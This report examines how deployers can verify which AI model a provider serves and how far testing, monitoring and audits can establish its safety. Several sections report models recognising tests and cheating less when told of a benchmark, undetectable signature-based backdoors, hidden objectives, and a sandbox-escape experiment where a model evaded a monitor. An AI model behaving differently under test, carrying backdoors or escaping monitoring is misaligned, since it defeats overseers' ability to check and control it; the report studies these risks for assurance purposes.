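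The new test's developers made that comparison themselves and had to adapt the older methods for it. The new test also failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the model developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help.

Checks are more exact if the host cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the checker knows the random seed the host used to choose the answer's words, and compares the answer with what the trusted model would have produced from that seed.

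### Closed models: detecting change without proving identity

All of these tests need reference answers the tester has reason to trust. For a closed model, only the developer can produce them, so how much the insurer can learn depends on whether it buys the model from the developer or from another company.

If the insurer buys from a reseller, it can use the developer's own API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of the 24 services checked, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the three resellers tested. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency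 Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface, and found substituted models and inaccurate bills. An insurer that buys from a well-known cloud host faces a much smaller risk than a customer of an anonymous reseller, but it can make the same comparison.

If the insurer buys from the developer, it can only compare the developer's service with the same service at an earlier time. The test can detect a change but cannot identify the model. If the developer had served a different model from the tested one since the first day, every later comparison would still show no change.

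However, detecting changes is cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the answer, which show how likely each candidate token was, and looked for lasting shifts. Such monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none at OpenAI, but could not confirm them. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

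Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues can detect changes in a served model from its text alone. This is useful because only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return log probabilities. Their method looks for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A very small change in the weights can make one of those words, which used to appear about half the time, disappear. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, using up to five such prompts for each, and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion.

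This kind of monitoring would be most useful together with a promise to disclose changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three duties for providers:

- to repeat the safety evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals;
- to update the documentation when answers to a large set of prompts drift past a threshold;
- to log and disclose any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the router.

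They expect providers to resist, because the duties would raise costs and reduce flexibility. If the insurer's contract included the third duty, and the insurer's monitoring showed a sudden shift but the provider had sent no notice, the insurer would have evidence that the provider had broken its promise. The provider might blame a hardware fault, but it would have to explain the shift.

A trusted auditor could supply the missing reference for a closed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes such a scheme. The developer gives the auditor access to the model once, and the auditor prepares secret test material that it can later use to check whether public responses are statistically consistent with the model it examined. The insurer would then depend on the auditor and on the developer having shown the auditor the right model.

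### Deployments named by a hash

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the scorecard, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link between a name and a fixed version in their sample. If a tester records the hash with the results, a customer can later request that exact version, and Replicate cannot give the same hash to a changed file.

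Abraham and Bucknall say the tester can verify that the served version is identical to the tested one. This holds only if Replicate runs the file that the hash identifies, and a customer can't check from outside whether it does.

### Hardware attestation

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. They do this with a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates so that even the host's operating system can't read or alter what is inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the version for current AI hardware, in which the main processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report. In outline, the process works like this:

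1. As the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
4. If both are right, the customer's software sends the request, encrypted so that only this environment can read it.

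The signature shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash. To learn anything about the model from this, the insurer needs information from three companies:

- The chip maker has to publish certificates for its keys and the correct measurements for its own firmware.
- The host has to publish its source code and a way to rebuild the program exactly, so that others can confirm which code the measurement belongs to. That code must also check the weights. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights and settings and refuses to load anything else.
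- The developer has to publish the hash of the weights it tested. Otherwise the insurer can confirm that it gets the same model every day, but not that this is the model in the system card.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends the signature to individual answers. It ties the hash of the weights to the system prompt, the input and the output, so the insurer could keep a signed record of which model wrote a particular claims decision.

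Cohere already offers customers hardware attestation. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a program on the customer's side checks Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service before sending any data. The code is open, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurements, which cover the firmware, operating system kernel, inference software and container policy. Cohere's description does not mention the model's weights, so a customer would have to look in the published code for a check on them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models in secure hardware, says it can prove exactly which model it is running.

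Large developers have used or explored the same technology mainly to protect data and weights. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of published figures, reports that Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only if its measurements match Google's "internal reference values". Outsiders cannot make this check because they do not have those values. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how such hardware could keep a model confidential while it runs, using a design that includes the signed proof that the expected code is running. Anthropic could also offer that proof to customers, but it would have to let them or an auditor they trust examine the code.

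The slowdown is not a serious obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second, though the wait for the first token was 16% longer.

NVIDIA does not claim that its H100 protects against sophisticated physical attacks, and the host has physical access to the machines. Services also don't always deliver the attestation they advertise. *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that regularly tests these services, lists models for which the host Venice returned no attestation or did not respond in time. The site also warns that a service can pass its checks without being private from end to end.

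### Safety tests inside secure hardware

Hardware attestation could also provide the link between the tested model and the served model that all nine providers in the scorecard lack. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the developer's model and an auditor's tests together in a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs the results, which go into a public registry. A customer can later check that the model answering its requests is the one in the registry. The paper describes a prototype built with Llama 3.1.

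The same method could work for closed models, because the auditor doesn't need to see the weights. Tinfoil described such a "clean room" in June 2026, in a project with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and the auditor receives only the results.

A signed record could include the number of test conversations as well as the model's identity, which would prevent the insurer's provider from claiming 4,000 conversations after running 400. But the developer might still run many tests in the secure hardware and publish only the best results, unless the registry recorded every run.

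### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, which here is the model's weights. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code tied to those exact weights that doesn't disclose them. With each answer, the provider then sends a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input.

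*NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. For each layer, the provider commits to the result and proves that it was computed correctly from the layer's input. The customer's software checks that the commitment to the weights belongs to the announced model, and accepts the answer only if every proof is valid. Verification should fail if the provider used different weights for even one layer.

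Producing these proofs has usually taken far longer than producing the answer:

| Source | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), testing an earlier system called zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 seconds to check |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | Three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, reading 16 tokens | 104 to 526 seconds to prove |
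| Attestable, a start-up, as reported by noze | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second on one H100 chip, 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check |

Attestable's figures, announced in August 2026, suggest that proofs for a useful model may be close to practical. The rows are not directly comparable because the hardware and conditions differ. As noze points out, Attestable had not published how long a proof takes from start to finish or which proof system it uses. Without knowing the proof system, outsiders can't assess how hard it would be to forge a proof. Attestable's method also handles at most about 16,000 tokens at a time. It rounds part of the calculation to whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly altered model, and the developer would have to run its safety tests on that version.

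Weaker guarantees take much less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the provider commit to a record of the whole calculation and then reveal only small parts of it for checking. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the customer has to accept an assumption about how different models behave internally, instead of relying on cryptography alone.

### Which parts of the system each check covers

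| Check | Weights and precision | System prompt and filters | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a trusted copy | Detects large enough differences | Detects effects on the answers, but not their cause | Detects substitution if it affects enough of the test requests |
| Monitoring a closed model | Detects changes since the first test | Same | Same |
| A hash from the host | Names the version, but the host must run it | Only what is in the package | Not covered |
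| Hardware attestation | Covered if the measured software checks the weights | Covered if they are part of the measured software | Covered if the customer encrypts the request for the attested environment |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Covered for the committed model | The prompt, if the proof includes it; filters only with a separate proof | Shows that the committed model answered that request |

Output tests can detect the widest range of changes, because any change that matters to the insurer should eventually show in the answers. They are also the only checks in the table that need no help from the provider. Signatures and proofs are more precise, but they cover only the parts of the system included in them. For example, a provider could prove that the right weights produced an answer, then pass the answer through a new filter that the proof doesn't cover.

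Providers have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Researchers have used log probabilities to recover parts of closed models, and several providers restricted a related feature after such work, according to Cai and colleagues. Details of providers' filters could also help attackers, as details of safety tests could. Neither reason applies to a hash of the weights, because it does not reveal them. Developers could publish one now, and deployers could use attested hardware, a proof or an auditor to check that the served model matches it. The code that runs a closed model is harder to disclose because it may contain valuable engineering work, but an auditor could inspect it in private and publish the expected measurement.

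Even if the insurer could be certain that the model reading its letters was the one tested, it would not know whether the model was safe for that work. In testing, 1 conversation in 200 was misleading, but the rate could be different for letters about burst pipes.

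## What a deployer can learn by testing a model itself

The insurer can measure the rate for letters about burst pipes by running its closed claims files through the agent, with the same instructions, tools and policy documents the agent will use at work. The provider can't run this test because it doesn't have the files or the agent.

Such tests are good at finding frequent failures. If the agent misquotes the policy in 1 letter out of 100, a test on 300 old letters has a 95% chance of catching at least one misquotation. Frequent failures also cause much of the known harm. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, by Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), analysed 874 reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that about half involved a model that was unreliable or broke down on unfamiliar inputs.

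The insurer's results may also differ from those in the system card. If 20 of 1,000 test letters, or 1 in 50, produce misleading answers, the published rate of 1 in 200 does not hold for the insurer's work, even if it was accurate for the provider's simulated conversations. The insurer should check that its contract allows such tests, since some providers restrict benchmarking.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

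In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which can read like any other work email. The harm is in the page it links to, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse many legitimate requests.

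The same applies to the insurer's agent. A draft that wrongly rejects a claim does little harm if an employee reads it carefully and corrects it, but much more if the software sends it automatically. The model is identical in both cases, so a deployer could not distinguish them by testing the model alone.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The correction is fair, because the insurer can add a human reviewer but can't retrain a closed model that flatters its users. It needs the provider's safety work as well as its own, and its tests measure the combined effect of both.

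Some failures appear only when components are combined. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suitable for a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. The language model responded appropriately to the input it received, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong.

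At the insurer, for example, a search tool might return last year's policy wording. The model would quote it faithfully, and the policyholder would get a wrong answer. Testing the complete agent would catch this, provided that someone compares the answers with the right policy.

Finding the cause is harder. Neumann and Singh point out that each company in the chain usually sees only the components it manages, and that downloading the model's weights doesn't reveal what other companies' software does around the model. The insurer can replace its own components one at a time, for instance by giving the model the correct page by hand, but it can't replace the provider's filters or router. Agents make the problem worse because they choose their tools as they go, so an agent handling a real claim may use a sequence of tools that no test covered.

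### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

A test with no failures is easy to misread. Suppose the agent sometimes invents an exclusion that is not in the policy, and does so with probability p on each letter. Suppose also that the letters are independent, so a mistake on one makes a mistake on the next no more likely. The probability of seeing no mistakes in n letters is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The insurer needs enough letters that a clean result would be unlikely if the failure rate were really p. By the usual standard, "unlikely" means a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

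n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It also means that a deployer who sees no failures in n trials can rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Average failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | About 600 | 50,000 |
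| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 10 |

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 letters with no invented exclusions. If the insurer found one, it would need about 47,000 letters in total to support the same claim. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent would still invent 1,000 exclusions in ten million uses.

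Someone also has to mark the answers. At two minutes each, 30,000 answers would take 1,000 hours. The insurer could have another AI model mark them, but if that model missed half of the invented exclusions, the insurer would need 60,000 clean results instead of 30,000.

The formula also applies to providers. Even if all 4,000 of the provider's simulated conversations had been clean, the provider could not have ruled out a rate of 1 in 2,000.

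The insurer can find more failures per hour by choosing difficult letters, such as those about unusual policies. But it can't then use the share of failures in that sample to estimate the rate in ordinary work unless it corrects for how it chose the letters.

### Why real use breaks the independence assumption

The calculation treats each letter as a separate draw from the same pool. If the insurer writes 300 test letters and has software produce 100 variants of each, it has 30,000 letters but only 300 different situations. If failures depend on the situation and not on the wording, a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100.

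Failures in use also come in clusters. A hard frost can bring in hundreds of letters about burst pipes within a week, and an agent that misunderstands the frost clause may get all of them wrong. The long-run failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000, but the insurer would face the failures all at once, when its staff had the least time to check drafts.

The mix of letters changes as well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The rate of a typical kind varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the system prompt during that time may explain part of this variation. Whatever the cause, a rate the insurer measured in March may be wrong by June.

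Some people also look for failures to exploit. A fraudster who discovers a phrase that gets claims approved will use it again and may sell it to others. A deployer can learn very little about how often that phrase works from the failure rate on honest letters.

### Models that notice tests

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and newer models have more of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. In 96% of episodes in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

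*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real conversations in a mixed set. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors.

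A deployer can't reliably tell from what a model writes whether it has detected that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

It is less clear how much noticing a test changes what a model does:

- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed the results substantially.
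- A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect. A line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single test environment.
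- Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in its own audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects, the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse, and the effect can differ between consecutive versions, so the insurer can't correct its results by a fixed amount.

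AISI's figure counts episodes in which the model considered the possibility, including any in which its behaviour stayed the same, so it does not mean that 96% of the insurer's test results are worthless. The figure also comes from a test that AISI designed, while the insurer can use letters that real policyholders wrote.

Evaluation awareness matters most for misconduct that a model could choose to hide. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless in tests and act differently in use. Evaluation awareness is less of a worry for ordinary errors, such as misreading a frost clause, because a model can't hide an error it hasn't noticed, although it may work more carefully if it recognises a test.

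### Replaying real letters

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied a kind of test that is hard to recognise. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests. It classed at least 98.9% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.12% of these replayed conversations and 5.38% of real traffic. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

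The forecasts from these replays were useful but uneven. Where the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model's release, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But they underestimated one habit of GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, mostly because the replay software differed from the live service. (The model used a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.)

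The researchers left out traffic from business customers' software and from ChatGPT's enterprise version, so their forecasts don't cover an insurer that builds its own agent. That gives the insurer a good reason to run replays itself. Whenever the provider announces a new version, the insurer could run last month's letters through it before switching.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent looks things up and changes records. The insurer can't let a test pay out claims, so it needs a copy of the policy database as it stood on the day of each letter. OpenAI's researchers built something similar for coding agents, using a copy of the code from the time of the original session and another model to imitate the tools. They then asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the fake 11.6% of the time with the simplest imitation and 49.5% of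 the time with the full set-up, which is about as often as guessing would.

The insurer can also run the same letters twice, once with an added line telling the agent that they are a test. If the results differ, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested. If they match, the insurer learns less, because the agent may have taken both runs for tests, or neither.

A company without customer letters can start from public conversations. When OpenAI's researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their estimates of real failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This may be accurate enough to roughly rank a chatbot's common problems. The researchers had not tested public data for agents.

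### Backdoors that no test can find

A deployer could run any number of replays without finding a backdoor, which stays hidden until an input contains its secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can build a backdoor that black-box tests have practically no chance of finding. The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject".

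The method uses digital signatures, which also protect software updates. The developer creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, then adds a step to the classifier that uses the public key to check whether one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the developer wants instead of its normal answer. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change an input so that it carries a valid signature.

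A tester without the key would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. The proof assumes that no feasible amount of computing can do this, so testing thirty billion letters would be no more useful than testing thirty thousand. Much of online security rests on the same assumption.

A tester who can inspect the program might spot the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, even someone with the complete network and its training data can't efficiently tell whether it contains a backdoor. The proof relies on further assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are, and it does not cover large language models.

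These results show that a clean test record can't rule out a backdoor if the developer is dishonest and skilled, but they aren't evidence that any provider has planted one. An honest provider could also unknowingly pass on a flaw that someone else introduced. Experiments in 2026 found that training data can pass safety checks and still give a model harmful or hidden behaviour.

### The case against relying on behavioural tests

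In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu extend this concern to AI regulation. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks from around the world. In their reading, many call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that it will not escape human control. The evidence developers supply comes mostly from tests of what the model does.

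Their main argument takes three steps:

1. A behavioural test records only a model's outputs.
2. A model that hides an objective during the test can produce the same outputs as a model that has no such objective.
3. The test record therefore can't show that the hidden objective is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as the claim that a tool's error rates are similar across groups of people.

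The weakest part of the paper is its account of what the law requires. The paper checks only four of the 21 documents against the original legal texts, and it acknowledges that its ratings involve judgement. The EU's rules, for instance, require providers of the most capable models to assess certain risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is far less than proving that a model has no hidden objectives.

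The logic is stronger, but the second step requires the model to tell tests from real use. If it can't, any hidden tendency that affects ordinary work should also appear in the tests about as often. A buyer that replays real letters can therefore estimate an upper limit for the rate of bad behaviour in its own work without knowing anything about the model's objectives. This is the best reply to the paper, and the OpenAI results suggest that replays can be made hard to tell from real use, at least for chats and for a model of GPT-5.2's ability.

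Replaying ordinary conversations does not reveal behaviour that ordinary work never triggers. A replay of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that occurs once in ten million, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge. It would also miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, or a model that misbehaves only once it gains powers it doesn't yet have. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that testing cannot verify a claim that a behaviour is completely absent.

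An insurer seldom needs such a claim. It can limit what the agent can do, for instance by capping payments and having an employee approve each decision. Seth and Sankarapu respond that these controls limit harm only while they work, and reveal nothing about the model. That is a serious gap for a regulator worried about a model with millions of users, but the insurer mainly wants to limit the harm, and it can test its own payment cap directly.

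### What downloadable weights add

| What the insurer wants to know | With black-box access | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent make common errors? | It can test its own files | Same tests, on a version that stays fixed |
| How often does it make rare errors? | It needs about 3/p clean tests | Same number, though internal signals may point to risky cases |
| Does recognising a test change the results? | It can compare letters with and without a test label | It can also alter the internal signals linked to recognising tests |
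| Is there a backdoor? | A well-made one is undetectable | Inspection may find it, but no method guarantees this |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Only if the objective affects behaviour in the tests | Internal signals may give extra evidence |

The lower rows depend on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. One of its simplest tools is the linear probe. Researchers record the numbers inside a model while it processes two kinds of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a simple formula that separates the two kinds. They can then use the formula to classify new answers.

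In one experiment cited by Seth and Sankarapu, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only 1 answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the insurer would get about 100 false alarms for every real case. Such a probe would help the insurer choose which drafts to check first, but it would be much less useful for deciding that a model is honest.

Access to the weights also gives deployers a way around evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on six models and found that all of them distinguish tests from real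 use internally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that "evaluation awareness" covers several abilities, and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one the tester measured.

Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to use interpretability, but they concede that it is not yet mature enough to certify a model. They propose a trial that combines a comparison of the model before and after safety training, a probe, and an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes. For models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they consider probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment feasible today inside secure hardware. For models with more than 405 billion, they call the full trial aspirational.

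A probe might give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Using several methods reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Another popular technique, which breaks a model's activity into separate "features", has often done worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

Few insurers could do this work. It would require building examples of deception in claims handling, training the probe and checking that it still worked after every change of model. The third kind of evidence also requires the model from before its safety training, which the developer may not have published. For most deployers, the main benefit of downloadable weights is that the model they test stays the one they use. Buyers of closed models depend on an auditor with deeper access for any test of the model's internals.

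### Monitoring after launch

Once the agent is in use, every letter can add to the evidence. If the insurer handles 100,000 letters a year and staff thoroughly recheck a random 3% of them, finding no invented exclusions in a year rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. Because the letters are real, the insurer doesn't need to make the test look realistic. But the check is slow, and any failure it finds too late harms policyholders.

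Employees who approve drafts also produce evidence, because each correction they make is a record of a failure. This works only if they read the drafts, which the insurer can check by occasionally inserting drafts with known errors and counting how many the employees catch.

Complaints are less balanced evidence, because policyholders have good reason to contest a wrongful rejection but little reason to report a wrongful payment. Few complaints might therefore mean that the agent is accurate or that it is too generous.

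Many companies also have a second AI model watch the first one's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Monitoring may also be getting less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than AISI expected.

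In one experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to ifeng, in the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, which still refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all episodes.

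The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. This suggests that the insurer should limit the agent's permissions so that it could do serious damage only through a long and conspicuous series of actions. For example, an agent that can draft letters but can't issue payments is easier to monitor than one that can do both.

### What deployers test in practice

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed 86 more. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned testing their models for safety, and ten had built a set of test cases. Some of this testing was superficial. One interviewee described picking a few questions at random to see whether the model gave safe answers. Another used transcripts of real customer support conversations, which is much closer to what the insurer should do.

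In the survey, between 16% and 27% of respondents, depending on the kind of risk, said they never tested for safety or did so only when necessary. Between 25% and 32% said the same about collecting users' feedback on safety. But 87% rated a model's reliability as very or extremely important. Many blamed missing benchmarks, poor documentation and a shortage of staff.

These figures are self-reported. The researchers found most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, and only about a tenth of the systems discussed could kill people or cause major damage if they failed. The study dates from 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. A large insurer with a compliance department may well do more.

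Half of the interviewees said they relied on other companies to follow good safety practice. This reliance is reasonable for properties a deployer can't test, such as the absence of a backdoor, but then someone with better access has to check those companies.

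## Third-party audits of AI developers

Thousands of companies may build on the same model, and its provider will not let them all read its test logs, question its staff or inspect the weights. It might give this access to one small outside team under a confidentiality agreement, and that team can then tell everyone else whether the provider's claims are true. Customers then have to trust the outside team instead of the company selling the model.

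In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) detail how such audits could work for the most advanced developers. They estimate very roughly that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If 10,000 business customers shared the larger sum, each would pay $60, far less than the insurer would spend on its own tests of the model. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes these audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI. They therefore have an interest in more auditing, though their account of current practice is unflattering to their own field.

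An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still mislead customers, as smelter audits did when each auditor saw only one smelter's books. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which readers draw conclusions about the whole from an audit of a part. For example, an auditor might test a provider's best-known model while the insurer uses a cheaper one, or the provider might relax a filter after the audit. The public service might also be secure while the weights sit on poorly protected training machines, where a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards. An audit should therefore cover the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making.

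### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to rely on an audit and what they still have to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What readers must still assume | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an API, with its written reasoning and the option of turning filters off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true, and its documents match what it does | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
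| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all weights and training data, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
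| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware itself | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed limits on retraining, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

Auditors look for mistakes and carelessness at AAL-1 and AAL-2. They try to detect deliberate deception by the company only at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

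The insurer's provider claims to have run 4,000 simulated conversations and had each one reviewed. An AAL-1 auditor would run some conversations of its own but take the figure of 4,000 from the provider's written statement. If the provider had run only 400, the auditor would probably not find out. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for the logs and rerun a sample, and might find that conversations were missing or that the provider had published only its best results. It might still miss the shortfall if the provider had forged the other 3,600 logs. An AAL-3 auditor would be harder to deceive because it would have had access to the provider's systems while the tests were running.

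AAL-2 would also help verify the provider's other claims. The auditor would compare the statistical signature of the model it examined with that of the model customers receive. It would see records of past incidents, so it could check whether the provider had notified customers within 72 hours. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 would add fairly little for the insurer, since it does almost nothing to verify the claims about process and organisation.

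### Why current practice stops at the lowest level

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and concluded that the best existing work reached AAL-1 and most fell short of it. Most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. Those with early access rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. Some found that the provider had updated the model halfway through their tests, which made the earlier results useless. Evaluators mostly tested models and seldom looked at how the company made decisions, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI from outside the companies.

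The main obstacles to reaching AAL-2 are money and organisation. An audit might cost $1 million or more, and developers and auditors would need more standard methods and agreed ways to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by the middle of 2026.

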